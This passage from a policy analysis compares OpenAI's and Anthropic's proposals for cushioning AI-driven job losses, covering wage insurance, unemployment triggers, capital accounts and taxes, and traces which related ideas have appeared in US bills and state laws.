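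There is no evidence that Ball was speaking for OpenAI. Five days before his X post on Social Security, Ball (2026) opened his team's blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age*, which includes a notice that the blog's posts convey their authors' views and not OpenAI's positions. The notice doesn't cover his X account, but the Social Security post also reads as personal opinion. The Common Dreams article includes no response from OpenAI.

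Ball's job makes his remarks harder to dismiss. He helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, and Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would work on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. His team reports to Kwon and covers proposals for legislation, according to *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of the industry. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing a position on how to close Social Security's shortfall.

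Ball's blog post raises a more serious challenge to the April paper. He argues that governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, which gives ordinary people some power over the state. If a government could raise its money from data centres and automate its bureaucracy, it would need them much less. OpenAI's plan to rely more on taxes from capital would protect public revenue, but it would also make the government slightly less dependent on its people. The danger is not inevitable, since Norway draws a great deal of revenue from oil and remains a democracy, though its democratic institutions were well established before the oil money arrived.

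### How Anthropic's framework compares

Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, is a useful comparison because it has the same commercial interest in AI spreading quickly. In June, it grouped its proposals by whether unemployment reaches about 5%, about 10%, or a level above any historical peak (Anthropic, 2026).

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | When a trigger is reached | Now |
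| Unemployment insurance | Expands at a threshold not yet set | Expands at around 10% unemployment, with automatic and uniform state triggers |
| Citizens' stake | National fund | Personal capital accounts now; a national fund is one option in the worst case |
| Portable benefits, shorter week, Right to AI | Proposed in April | Not proposed |
| Slowing job losses | Tax credits for keeping staff | Tax credits, then regulation if disruption outruns the economy's ability to adapt |
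| Taxes | Capital gains, corporate income and AI returns | Capital gains, consumption or AI use, as options in the worst case |
| Offer to pay | A reported 5% of its shares | Its "fair share", with no sum |

OpenAI and Anthropic both support wage insurance, training, tax credits for employers that retain staff, and more investment in work that depends on people. Both also want better data, and Anthropic would require AI developers, including itself, to report how customers use their systems and what happens to workers.

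Anthropic gives legislators more that they can use. It ties most of its proposals to existing programmes, such as Extended Benefits and the savings accounts that the government now opens for newborns. It also cites evidence against some of them, including disappointing results from studies of wage insurance in Canada and Germany. It concedes that capital accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. A $1,000 deposit earning 5% a year would grow to about $1,280 after five years, less than three weeks of the claims processor's unemployment benefits.

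A serious weakness of Anthropic's thresholds is that help could come too late. Anthropic would pay monthly support to young people who cannot find a first job, but not until the national unemployment rate reaches 10%, which has happened in only three downturns since the Second World War. The payroll studies suggest that some young people are already losing out.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most over the pace of change. If jobs disappear faster than the economy can adapt, Anthropic would support regulation to slow the losses, provided it applied to every firm. OpenAI's "speed limits" concern the safety of powerful systems, and its April ideas for workers would mostly help people adjust to whatever pace companies choose.

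Neither company has agreed to a tax rate. Anthropic puts new taxes in its worst-case scenario, for which it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies", so its promise to pay could remain untested through a severe recession. It would let AI companies' shares help fund the capital accounts sooner, but does not say how many of its own shares it would contribute. OpenAI's reported offer does include a figure, but no agreement has followed.

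### Which ideas have reached legislation

Several of OpenAI's ideas appear in bills or laws, but that alone does not show that the paper influenced them. Stronger evidence would be a sponsor crediting the paper, a bill copying its wording, or lobbying records showing that OpenAI worked on the text. A law passed before the paper was published cannot have been influenced by it. Copying is unusually hard to detect here because the paper omits the rates and thresholds that would make its proposals recognisable.

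| Idea | Closest bill or law | Status | Link to the April paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable benefits | Utah's 2023 law and similar state laws | In at least ten states | The model came first |
| Adaptive safety net | Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Introduced October 2026 | Later, but builds on older reform bills |
| Shorter week | Sanders's 32-hour bill | Introduced 2024 | Came first, and is compulsory |
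| Worker voice | PRO Act | Passed the House in 2021 | Came first, and relies on unions |
| Public Wealth Fund | Sanders's AI wealth fund bill | Introduced June 2026 | Later, but takes ten times the stake OpenAI reportedly offered |
| Right to AI | Montana's Right to Compute Act | Law since 2025 | Similar name, different purpose |

The portable benefits laws passed since April follow a model that delivery and ride companies were already promoting. Wyden's bill most closely matches the safety net OpenAI proposed, since it would extend support automatically as unemployment rose. But Democrats had been trying to fix the triggers for such extensions for years.

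The paper's influence is most plausible in the debate over public stakes in AI companies, where Altman has lobbied both parties directly. But he raised that idea with the Trump administration more than a year before the paper appeared. None of these bills closely matches the family benefit or the micro-grants for new businesses. Senator Van Hollen's proposal for federally backed jobs overlaps with OpenAI's proposal on human-centred work, though public employment schemes go back to the New Deal.

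Governments have acted mainly on the cheapest idea, portable benefits with voluntary contributions. No federal law has yet created a new AI safety net. The next scheduled change, the Medicaid work test due in January, conflicts with OpenAI's stated first step of getting existing programmes working.

The pending federal bills will lapse in January too, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Wyden will probably look for industry support. OpenAI could endorse his bill, ask for changes to its triggers, or explain why it prefers another approach. Legislators would learn more from any of these than from another set of ideas.
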